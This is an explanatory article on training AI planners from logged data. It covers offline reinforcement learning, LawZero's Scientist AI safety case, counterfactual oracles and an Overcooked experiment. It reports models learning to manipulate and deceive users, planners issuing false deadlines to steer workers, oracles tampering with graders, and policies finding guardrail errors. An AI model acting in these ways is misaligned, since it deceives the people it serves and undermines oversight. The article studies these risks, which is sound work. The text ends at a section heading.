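# Training AI planners on recorded outcomes, without feedback from their own plans

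## How a planner can learn from recorded outcomes alone

An AI planner takes in a description of a situation and outputs a plan, which an executor (a person, a team or another machine) carries out. Developers often improve a planner by trial and error, using the results of its plans to adjust it. They can instead collect a fixed set of past situations, plans and outcomes before training starts, and train the planner only on these records, called logged data. The results of the planner's own plans therefore never affect its training.

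Most people who train on recorded outcomes do so because trial and error would be too expensive or would hurt someone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the standard tutorial on the subject, gives the example of medicine, where a half-trained system can't be allowed to treat patients in order to learn from the results, but hospitals already hold years of treatment histories. A newer reason is AI safety. If a planner never learns from the results of its own plans, training seems unable to teach it to steer the people who carry them out. It remains to be settled whether training on records really removes the incentive to steer people, and how much worse the planner performs when it meets situations, or proposes plans, that the records do not cover.

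### The vocabulary, at a parcel depot

Suppose a company wants to train a planner on records from a parcel depot. Each morning, a dispatcher looks at the backlog, the drivers on shift and the weather, then writes a plan for who drives which route, in what order, and when they should be back. The drivers carry out the plan, and in the evening the depot counts the parcels that arrived on time. After three years, the depot has records of several hundred such days.

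In the usual notation, the situation is a state $s$, the plan is an action $a$, the day's count is a reward $r$ and the whole file is a dataset $D$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each plan in each situation. People's habits count as policies too. The behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ is the mixture of policies followed by the people or systems that chose the plans in the file, which here are dispatchers of varying skill.

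One recorded week is an episode, and its return $R$ is the total reward over the episode. A week with 90, 85, 95, 80 and 100 on-time parcels has a return of 450. (Many texts shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes no difference in this example.) A value function is a learned estimate of the return still to come. Given Wednesday morning's backlog, $V(s)$ might be 240 parcels for the rest of the week. $Q(s,a)$ is the estimate for the same morning if every van goes north first. These estimates matter because a plan that gets many parcels delivered on time today can leave a backlog for tomorrow. The file contains only rewards, so the learner has to estimate the values.

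### Four kinds of training

| Training | Data | What training maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning | Results of the planner's own plans, gathered during training | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]$, the average return when $\pi$ itself acts |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Situations, plans and rewards in $D$ | $\hat{J}_D(\pi)$, an estimate of that same average made from $D$ alone |
| Plain imitation | Situations and plans in $D$, without rewards | $\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$ |
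| Return-conditioned model | Situations, plans and the returns that followed, in $D$ | $\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,R)\sim D}[\log \pi(a \mid s, R)]$ |

In online reinforcement learning, the learner repeatedly acts, observes the reward and adjusts its policy. Offline reinforcement learning has the same aim, but the learner uses only recorded data and "never queries the environment" (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Typically it estimates a value function from the data and then favours the plans with the highest estimated value. The older term "off-policy" is looser, since an off-policy learner can use data collected by others but often keeps collecting its own.

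Imitation does not use the reward. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes its dataset as pairs of situations and actions. The learner raises the probability of whatever the dispatchers wrote, giving a bad dispatcher's plans as much weight as a good one's.

A return-conditioned model also predicts what the dispatchers wrote, but it takes the return that followed as an additional input. Training does not reward high returns as such. In the best-known version, *Decision Transformer* (2021), the user enters a high return when using the model and takes the action it predicts.

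How much the choice of learning method matters depends on the recorded data. Rawat gave seven learners the same 500 recorded episodes of a shop pricing perishable stock, and scored each against the best possible pricing rule. Plain imitation reached 96.8% of the optimum, and two return-conditioned models reached 96.3% and 97.0%. Three offline reinforcement learners with safeguards against overrating unrecorded actions scored about 92%, and one without safeguards scored 24.7%. The recorded pricing rule was already close to optimal, which favors imitation. When Rawat made the recorded prices almost random, the return-conditioned models fell to 86%, but imitation still scored well because the sensible price was still the most common one in each situation.

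### Why cutting the loop looks safe

Online training can teach manipulation without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on simulated user feedback, and the models reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. This can happen without any plan to manipulate, because some outputs happen to sway a susceptible user, and training on the better ratings makes such outputs more common in the next round.

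The depot's planner cannot go through that cycle. Suppose its developers run the same training, with the same file and random seed, in two worlds that are identical until the file closes. After that, drivers obey any deadline the planner writes in one world and ignore deadlines in the other. All three methods that work from the file produce exactly the same planner in both worlds. Online reinforcement learning would produce different planners, because in the world where drivers obey, the training would include outcomes that show deadlines work.

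*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety argument on this property, for a system that makes predictions rather than plans. The paper also identifies less obvious ways the feedback loop can return. Developers might save several versions of a model and keep the one that did best after release, or add the results of its outputs to the data of the training run in progress. The proposal forbids both, but it allows later outcomes into the dataset of a subsequent run as ordinary observations. At the depot, this would mean retraining next year on a file that includes the weeks run on the planner's own plans. If feedback from a model's own plans means any route by which their real consequences change its training or selection, then yearly retraining is a slower form of feedback.

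Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that robots and language models now routinely learn further from experience after offline training on a fixed file. The two-worlds argument no longer applies when that later stage updates the model on its own results.

### Three claims about incentives

The claim that the planner has no incentive to steer its executors can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

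*There is no training pressure to influence execution.* No update favours a model because its own plans changed how people carried them out. This holds by construction when the file of recorded outcomes is fixed and every feedback route is closed. Because it is a property of the training procedure, an auditor could in principle check it by examining the code, the data and how the developers chose the final version.

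*The planner has learned no influence from its records.* This is a good deal stronger, and the depot's own file may refute it. Suppose one plan in ten carried a false deadline (vans back by three, though the depot stays open until five). The drivers hurried, and 40% of those days turned out very good, against 10% of the days with honest plans. An imitator will write false deadlines about 10% of the time, as the dispatchers did. A return-conditioned model set to produce a very good day will write them about 31% of the time, since that is their share among the very good days:

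$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.31$$

An offline reinforcement learner picks the plan with the highest estimated return, so it will write them nearly every morning unless something else in the file counts against them. None of these planners affected a driver during training. The influence was already in the data, and the two methods that use outcomes amplified it. The file doesn't have to contain a complete example of successful influence either. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained an agent on recorded games between people. None of the games showed successful influence on the new task, but the agent still learned to steer its human partners.

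*The system has no acquired goal.* An acquired goal is an aim that the trained system itself pursues in use, whatever signal trained it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what training optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. Once training ends, the training objective has no further effect, and the outputs come from whatever procedure the finished network implements. The paper's toy example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores in training, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects shows which goal the agent learned.

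That ambiguity does not depend on online feedback. If every good week at the depot was also a week in which drivers asked few questions, then "few questions" fits the recorded data as well as "parcels on time" does, and a planner that pursued it would have a reason to write plans that discourage questions. This is far-fetched for a small model that maps backlogs to routes, since there is little reason to think such a model pursues anything. It is less far-fetched for a large language model, because training on fixed data can produce dispositions much broader than the data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes how fine-tuning a well-behaved model on a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad behaviour on inputs well outside that set. A broad disposition is not yet a goal, but the absence of feedback did not prevent it. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system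 which optimises for something of its own could emerge even under their scheme, but they argue that dangerous versions should be rare and that training has no signal to steer the model towards them.

### What a fixed file leaves uncorrected

To do better than the dispatchers, the planner has to write plans that they did not write, which is why Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions. The situations and actions that arise when the learned policy is in use therefore differ from those in the records. This difference is called distribution shift. Part of it comes directly from the planner's different choices. The rest comes from the situations those choices lead to, such as a noon with every van in the north and a backlog in the south, which no dispatcher had to deal with.

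Coverage is how well the records represent the situations and actions that a given policy would lead to. Ni and colleagues use a simple test, under which an action has support in a situation if its share of the recorded actions there exceeds some small threshold. A situation missing from the file supports nothing at all. A finer measure compares frequencies:

$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_\beta}(s,a)}$$

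Here $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy, and $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. If the best policy would send the vans out before dawn in snow on 30% of mornings, and the dispatchers did so on 3%, the ratio for that situation and action is 10. According to results that Rawat surveys, the number of records sufficient for near-optimal planning grows in proportion to $C^*$. If the best policy depends on something the dispatchers never did, $C^*$ is infinite, and no method can guarantee an improvement on the dispatchers.

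Rawat works through a small example of this. An operator must decide whether to keep or replace an engine, at low or high mileage. The log holds forty examples of each combination except replacing at high mileage, which the best policy requires. The true value of that missing choice is 4.31, against 4.08 for keeping the engine. A standard offline method left it at the default value of 0, and a method that deliberately scores unrecorded actions low assigned it −2.78. Both valued keeping the engine at about 2.0, so both would wrongly keep it. A thousand more examples of the other three combinations would not change that choice. An online learner that sometimes tries an action at random would eventually replace a high-mileage engine and revise its estimate. Overestimating a bad plan does more damage than underestimating a good one, because training then selects for the bad plan.

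Data with good coverage can still be confounded, meaning that some unrecorded factor affects both the choice and the outcome. In Shao's example, airline ticket prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a learner without the calendar may conclude that higher prices sell more tickets. The depot's false deadlines could be confounded in the same way. If dispatchers mostly wrote them on days when they knew traffic would be light, the planner would learn to write them even if they never made a driver hurry.

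Errors can also compound over a long sequence of decisions. Levine and colleagues analyse a very favourable setting where every recorded action is right and the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in situations like those recorded. One mistake can put the learner in a situation the file does not cover, where that error rate no longer applies and every remaining step may go wrong. Over $H$ steps, the best available bound on the expected number of mistakes therefore grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If an expert instead labels the situations that the learned policy itself reaches, and training continues on those labels, the bound grows only as $H\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the first bound allows a mistake at every step, while the second allows about one in total.

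The correction trains the policy on the consequences of its own actions, which the safety argument rules out, so developers cannot use the correction and still rely on that argument. How much they lose by forgoing the correction depends on the kind of planner. A planner that issues a single complete plan and then stops has $H = 1$, so its errors do not compound, but gaps in coverage still affect it. A planner that replans after every delivery has both problems.

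## Scientist AI: an argument that training on a fixed dataset removes the incentive

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, has taken the safety argument for fixed data further than anyone else. The core of its proposed system, Scientist AI, is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05. The safety case that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 sets requirements for training and proves what would follow from them, but it reports no trained system.

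People act on forecasts, so an AI forecaster has some influence over whether its forecasts turn out to be right. This means it may not be harmless, even though it only answers questions.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio described an AI so trusted that voters elect whichever candidate it predicts will win. Either prediction would then be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which future the AI brings about. Training that rewards the accuracy of published forecasts can also teach a system to make the world easier to forecast.

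Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way round this called the counterfactual oracle. (An oracle is an AI whose only actions are answers to questions.) On a small random share of occasions, nobody sees the oracle's answer. An automated system stores the answer, waits for the real outcome and scores one against the other. On every other occasion the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. Let $E$ be the event that the answer stays hidden, $I_E$ a variable that equals 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise, $F$ the quantity in question and $o$ the answer. The reward is

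$$R = I_E \, S(F, o), \qquad \text{for example } S(F,o) = -(F-o)^2$$

Only a hidden answer can get a nonzero score, and a hidden answer cannot affect $F$. The best answer is therefore $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the average value of $F$ when nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because it could work only if someone read it, and then its score would be zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned a base profit $b$ if the forecast $q$ stayed hidden, and $0.7b + 0.6q$ if investors and customers saw it. The network trained only on hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company with a base profit of 6, it would forecast 6, and the company would earn 7.8 if that forecast were published. A network that learned from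 its published forecasts would settle on 10.5, the value at which forecast and profit agree ($0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$). So the counterfactual oracle is less accurate when people read its forecasts, but it has no incentive to influence them.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram, in which the actual state of the world has no influence on the oracle's reward. The lost accuracy may not matter for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. For example, a town deciding whether to build a flood wall needs to know what happens if nobody heeds the forecast.

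Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the design in machine-learning terms. Hiding an answer means selecting that episode for training. The oracle learns from labels that its outputs did not influence, it keeps learning while in use, and a random draw picks the training episodes after it has answered. Because the oracle cannot predict which episodes will be used for training, those episodes cannot differ noticeably from the rest. New training episodes also keep arriving as the world changes. LawZero's design uses a fixed dataset instead of live episodes, so it lacks the oracle's main defence against distribution shift.

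### Several oracles at once

A commenter on Dai's post points out a gap in the design. Suppose several groups each build a counterfactual oracle for the stock market, and each chooses its own random times to hide answers. When one group hides its answer, the others' answers are still public and move the market. Each oracle then trains on outcomes that the other oracles helped cause.

In the company example, suppose oracles A and B forecast the same company, hidden answers are rare, and either oracle's published forecast has the influence described above. Oracle A learns from episodes in which only B's forecast was public, so it settles on $q_A = 0.7b + 0.6q_B$. Oracle B likewise settles on $q_B = 0.7b + 0.6q_A$. The only solution is $q_A = q_B = 1.75b$, which is 10.5 for a company with a base profit of 6. Both oracles reach the self-confirming forecast that hiding should have prevented, although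 neither learned from an episode in which its own answer was public.

Armstrong and O'Rourke had warned about a narrow version of this problem, saying that nobody should put the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer. The groups could also share a single random draw, so that all the answers are hidden together, but competitors would have to agree to that.

A fixed dataset prevents the problem within a training run because no new forecast from anyone enters the data, but the problem can return across runs. If two companies retrain every year on public records, each company's training data will contain the effects of the other's forecasts, and the same equations apply with a year's delay. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single Predictor and leave interacting Predictors to future work.

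### How consequence-invariant training works

Developers first convert raw sources into two kinds of record. Measurements, program outputs and proved theorems enter as facts. Almost everything else enters as a communication act, which records that someone made a claim. For example, a record might say that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record is true even though the claim is false. An ordinary language model would learn to produce such sentences, whereas the Predictor has to explain why someone wrote them. Training also makes the Predictor assign a probability that each recorded claim is true. The developers then freeze the dataset, $D_n$.

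The developers begin with a prior $P_0$, a probability distribution over causal models of the world that gives higher probability to models with short descriptions. Weighting each model by how well it explains the frozen data $D_n$ gives the Bayesian posterior, $P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$. Training minimises an objective $J(Q)$ that measures how far the Predictor $Q$ is from $P_n$ and reaches zero only when they match. Since $P_n$ depends only on the prior and the frozen data, the correct answer to every question, including questions about the future, is fixed before the Predictor answers any. Nobody can compute $P_n$ exactly, so a real Predictor would only approximate it.

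Consequence invariance restricts how a Predictor is trained. The objective, the update rule and the choice of final version must not favour a Predictor because of what releasing its answers would cause. The rule covers predicted and desired consequences as well as actual ones, so it is stricter than a ban on live feedback. For example, developers could not simulate the effects of each answer and reward the answers whose effects they prefer.

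Bengio and colleagues also give the rule a mathematical form. Let $\sigma$ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails for every coin tossed after training. Let $\sigma Q$ be the Predictor with its questions relabelled in the same way. Write $T(Q \to Q')$ for the probability that the next training update turns Predictor $Q$ into Predictor $Q'$. Training is consequence-invariant when, for every such $\sigma$ and every pair of Predictors,

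$$T(Q \to Q') = T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q')$$

Training then cannot favour a future over its mirror image. The paper's example is a number $z$ that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of an upward move equals the published forecast whenever that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range is correct. A Predictor could steer $z$ towards +10 by forecasting 3/4 when $z$ is below 10 and 1/4 when it is above, and its forecasts would still be perfectly calibrated. A Predictor with the mirror symmetry cannot do this, because any upward pull at $z$ has to come with an equal downward pull at $-z$.

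The authors acknowledge that the protection has limits. A Predictor that held the number near zero would satisfy the symmetry requirement, since mirroring leaves that behaviour unchanged. In general, the protection depends on how many relabellings the Predictor's questions can express, which the paper does not analyse. The requirement also applies to the training process as a whole, but an individual half-trained Predictor with lopsided errors will usually violate the symmetry.

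None of this stops the Predictor from forecasting the effects of its own answers. The framework has a separate variable, $\widetilde{Q}$, for the answer that the system releases, and training covers questions of the form

$$Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

This is the probability of $y$, in context $x$, if someone sets the released answer to $q$. The $\mathrm{do}$ marks an intervention. An early deadline written by a depot dispatcher is evidence that the dispatcher expected light traffic, but one set by an outsider is not evidence about the traffic and can only affect what happens afterwards. Treating released answers as interventions therefore keeps the Predictor from mistaking its own outputs for evidence. In the company example, it should forecast a profit of 7.8 if the system releases 6, and 10.5 if it releases 10.5. No training signal passes back through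 $\widetilde{Q}$, so learning that a forecast raises profits does not make the Predictor more likely to give that forecast.

The Predictor has to learn about these effects from records that predate it. The framework assumes that every mechanism operating in the future also appears in the past. The paper suggests adding small staged examples of self-affecting forecasts to the data. Where the records contain nothing similar, the Predictor's answer comes mostly from its prior, so the coverage problem applies here too.

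Ordinary code outside the network, called the scaffold, decides what to release. It searches for an answer $q$ that the Predictor would still give if $q$ were released, $q = Q(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q))$. In the election example, at least two answers meet this condition, and the scaffold chooses between them by a written rule, such as taking the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. A choice between the two futures is still necessary, but it now happens in code that people can read instead of inside a neural network.

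The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a harmful event compared with withholding it. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.) If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would yield a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe would work and a 30% risk of harm from releasing that figure, so the scaffold returns no prediction.

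### The theorem and its assumptions

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, and the main theorem bounds the probability of this. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than an allowance $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answers. ($P_n$ is the judge of how likely $H$ is.) Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss $J$, and let $\nu_t$ give the probabilities of the different Predictors that training might have reached by step $t$. Then at every step,

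$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the share of randomly initialised Predictors that are dangerous, in the band where that share is highest. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within any band. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training raises that share by at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

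The proof is only a few lines of algebra. What matters is whether the two numbers are small, and nobody can compute either of them directly. The full safety case needs a good deal more than the theorem does:

| Assumption | What has to be true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limited enrichment | $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite, and training reaches only Predictors that random initialisation could also produce | The one condition the theorem formally needs |
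| Rarity | $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small for the harm in question | Informal argument that serious harm takes many coordinated errors |
| Consequence invariance | No training signal depends on what released answers cause, and the scaffold follows audited rules | A design rule; hard to certify from behaviour |
| Honest target | $J$ is zero only at $P_n$, and training gives enough weight to questions about harm | A design rule without a finished algorithm |
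| Neutral inputs | Nobody has engineered the prior or the data so that $P_n$ itself leads to harm | Assumed |
| Adequate guardrail | Even with a perfect Predictor, all the released answers together add no more than $A_{\text{safe}}$ | Needs checking for each use, since small risks can add up |
| Safe silence | Withholding an answer is the cautious choice | Depends on the use |
| Accuracy | The prior includes a correct model, the data are informative, past mechanisms persist, and the Predictor understands its questions and converges on $P_n$ | Partly assumed, partly argued informally |

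An appendix derives a sharper bound for each loss band $B$:

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous} \mid B) \le \exp\left[K_B(t) + K_B^{\mu} + \log N_H(B) - d_B\Psi_B\right]$$

Here $d_B$ is roughly the number of different questions on which Predictors in the band can vary, and $\Psi_B$ measures how fast dangerous error patterns become rarer as that number grows. $N_H(B)$ counts the patterns that would cause the harm, and the two $K$ terms measure how far training and initialisation favour those patterns. The bound is tiny if the last term is much larger than the others. This version also assumes that dangerous patterns become exponentially rarer as $d_B$ grows, and that training favours some Predictors over others only through features available to the optimiser, such as gradients.

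Bengio and colleagues consider a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved replies to each, or 10,000 errors in total. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

This is probably the weakest step in the argument. The authors say that the theorem does not assume independence, but independence is what makes the number so small. A single general tendency to underrate psychological harm would produce all 10,000 errors together, and it need not be much rarer than one of those errors. Fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples shows that neural networks generalise in this way. The authors concede in the appendix that the exponent can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes.

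The theorem requires agentic predictors to be rare among random networks *with the same loss as the trained one*. At low loss, these would be networks that are superb predictors by chance, and nobody knows what share of superb predictors contain some goal-directed process. Bengio has described weaker conditions. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network could not do.

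The paper proposes testing the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by training many networks and searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not establish it. Even if the claim about enrichment is wrong, the Predictor approaches $P_n$ with enough computation, and it is then safe if the guardrail is adequate. This result does not cover the imperfect Predictors produced earlier in training, and any Predictor people use will be imperfect.

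### Training pressure and acquired goals

The claim about training pressure is much stronger than the theorem and does not depend on it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers had expected to train oracles by rewarding good predictions indefinitely. Such an oracle could gain by lying now to get more computing power later, or to make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Training on a fixed dataset never rewards this, because the score does not include future accuracy.

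Whether the finished network has aims of its own is a separate question. Bengio and colleagues write in the introduction on LawZero's website that the Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes its predictions bring about. In the text dated July 14, 2026, they write that it "is given no stake". The argument supports only the second wording.

The discussion under Dai's post shows why the difference matters. Dai first thought that reward hacking was impossible if a simple program compared the oracle's stored answer with an independently produced label. Alex Turner objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which the oracle might find a way to affect. Dai came to accept that training could produce either a model that minimises its real error or one that minimises the number the grader computes. The two behave identically until they have an opportunity to tamper with the grader.

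The commenters also disagreed about whether a model might acquire aims that extend beyond the current question. One argued that gradient descent should remove any such tendency, since sacrificing accuracy now for accuracy later raises the current loss. Another replied that models with longer-term aims might be simpler and so easier to find in training, but neither had experiments to settle the disagreement.

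Fixing the dataset helps with part of this, because the labels exist before training starts and no answer can change them. It also removes another danger on Dai's list, that an oracle might start serving a hostile agent because it expects that agent to take control of the oracle's future training signal. A Predictor trained once on a fixed dataset has no future training signal in that run. But a network that acquired an aim during training could still pursue that aim when used.

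Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden optimiser could do damage only through its answers. To cause serious harm, it would have to depart from $P_n$ on many questions about harm, the objective penalises such departures, and coordinated ones should be rare. But this reply depends on how many of those questions training covers. The objective $J$ covers the whole family of questions, while a real run samples a small part of it, so a network that went wrong only on unusual questions would incur almost no penalty. Bengio and colleagues also accept that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting a model to report what it internally represents. Anything the Predictor represents but cannot express in language could stay hidden.

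The paper also answers several other objections. One is that the Predictor might learn what people say about psychology or politics rather than what is true, because nearly all the records outside mathematics and science are communication acts. The paper replies that a single underlying fact often explains many people's claims more simply than separate explanations would, which should make the Predictor more likely to learn the fact. It treats this as a premise that needs testing. Another objection is that exact Bayesian inference is intractable. The paper replies that the system can use wide safety margins and decline to answer when it is uncertain. That is reasonable, but a guardrail that often declines is less useful.

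The system LawZero expects to build first also departs from the theory. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees require training from scratch, and that fine-tuning an existing model on the new objective would lose them. He still thinks fine-tuning is worth trying as a cheaper way to gather evidence, but a fine-tuned model starts with whatever dispositions its earlier training gave it.

### When the output is a plan

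Turning a Predictor into a planner takes one extra step. At the parcel depot, the scaffold would list candidate plans, use the Predictor to estimate the probability of a very good day under each, and issue the plan with the highest probability. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, recalled that critics once objected to the proposal because this conversion was so easy. Bengio now presents the conversion as the way to build a safe agent.

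Suppose false deadlines cause very good days 40% of the time, while honest plans do so 10% of the time. An honest Predictor reports both figures correctly, and the scaffold then issues a false deadline every morning, even though training never rewarded influence and the Predictor may have no aims. The influence comes from searching over plans for the best outcome, and consequence-invariant training does not limit that search. The guardrail could prevent the deception, but only if someone has listed deceiving drivers as a harm. LawZero accepts that its training does not produce "a saint", since the Predictor can recognise a breach of a moral principle without being committed to that principle.

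Searching for the plan with the highest estimated chance of success also favours plans that the Predictor overestimates. If 1,000 plans each have a 50% chance of success, and the Predictor's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest estimate will typically be about 82%. Bengio compared this to jailbreaking, because a capable enough policy can find the inputs on which a guardrail errs. The suggested remedy is for the network to estimate its own uncertainty, so that the system can reject doubtful cases, and for developers to train the policy and the guardrail together, without optimising the policy hard where the guardrail is unreliable.

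The published theorem does not cover that design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, excludes agentic systems built on the Predictor from the safety case, along with deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes. It describes agentic extensions as current research. A forecaster can usually stay silent with little harm, but a depot without a plan delivers nothing, so Bengio and colleagues say that agentic uses need a different baseline, a conservative default action.

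The counterfactual oracle has a more basic problem with plans, because a plan has no outcome unless someone carries it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed a similar problem in medicine. Asking their oracle whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment while the answer is hidden. This is possible when doctors have already chosen the treatment, but if the oracle writes the plan, people have to read it to test it, so it is no longer hidden.

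Records of other people's plans avoid this difficulty because those plans already have outcomes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could learn from the recorded experience of any agent. Wiblin raised the long-standing worry that such a system would fall behind one that runs its own experiments. Bengio answered that a good predictor can estimate how much each possible experiment would teach. An agent built on top of it could therefore choose experiments, while the guardrail screened out harmful ones. The system would learn from the results only when it was retrained or fine-tuned. Training the Predictor directly on the effects of its own actions would be faster, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it would bring back the selection pressure the design is meant to exclude.

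Some methods that learn from fixed records are not consequence-invariant. Plain imitation satisfies the rule against rewarding predicted consequences, but offline reinforcement learning breaks it by favouring policies whose plans it estimates would have good results. A return-conditioned model satisfies the rule during training, but selection for outcomes begins when a user asks it for a high return.

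## The Overcooked experiment: learning to influence people from recorded games

If past outcomes depended partly on how people reacted, an offline reinforcement learner's estimates reflect those reactions, so the learner could come to influence people without ever having interacted with one. Hong and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, with real people as partners.

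Two players share a small kitchen laid out as a grid and try to deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. For each soup, they carry three onions or tomatoes to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or use whatever is in front of them. People tend to do the next job that comes up and rarely try to change what their partner is doing.

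### A strategy nobody had played

For the first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps in which pairs of people played for the ordinary score. In 5 more games, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other player knowing. The resulting confusion added useful examples of unusual situations to the data.

The researchers then changed the scoring so that a soup counted double in one kitchen if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. Nobody in the recorded games had played for either bonus, but the records show what happened at every step, so the researchers could recompute the rewards under the new rules. They trained the agent on the relabelled records with conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated value of actions the records seldom contain.

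They compared this agent with one that imitated all the recorded games, one that imitated only the ten highest-scoring games, and one that learned by self-play in a simulator. Ten people served as partners, playing 30 games of 400 steps for each method in each kitchen. The offline learner scored highest throughout, and its lead was larger under the new scoring.

Part of that lead probably has nothing to do with influence, because an imitator copies people who were playing for a different score and would do badly on the new tasks even with a partner whose behaviour never changed. The agent's behaviour in the kitchen with the delivery bonus is better evidence of influence. It put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner dropped their onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues found no example of this strategy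 in the training data.

They also report that pairs scored much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, and take this as a sign that coordination improved. This is weaker evidence, since the first soup takes time to make and people get better with practice.

### How value learning joins pieces of different games

The agent could find the plate strategy because value learning does not score whole games. It scores each action by its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to:

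$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the following example. Suppose the agent is holding a plate, and a soup is worth 2 points if the partner delivers it and 1 point if the agent does. If the agent carries the plate to the pot and serves the soup itself, it earns 1 point.

In two recorded games, a player in this position put the plate down near their partner by mistake, and no delivery followed. Based on those two games alone, putting the plate down is worth nothing. In eight other games, a plate was already near the partner for some other reason, and in seven of them the partner picked it up and delivered a soup. The situation "plate near partner" therefore occurs ten times in the file and leads to 14 points in total, an average of 1.4. The learner uses this average to value putting the plate down,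 which now has a higher value than carrying it to the pot. The new strategy combines an action that players took by mistake with the way partners responded in other games.

Researchers call this stitching. Conservative Q-learning does not prevent it, because the file contains every individual step and only the sequence is new. Auditors who looked only for complete examples of manipulation would therefore miss the danger.

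Stitching can also go wrong, because it assumes that a plate near the partner has the same effect however it got there. The agent saw the kitchen as a list of 64 numbers, which included the relative positions of the other player and the nearest plate but not who put the plate down or why. If the partners in those seven games had put the plates there themselves, meaning to come back for them, 1.4 would be too high. Only games with real people could show that the strategy worked.

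### Blocking the onions

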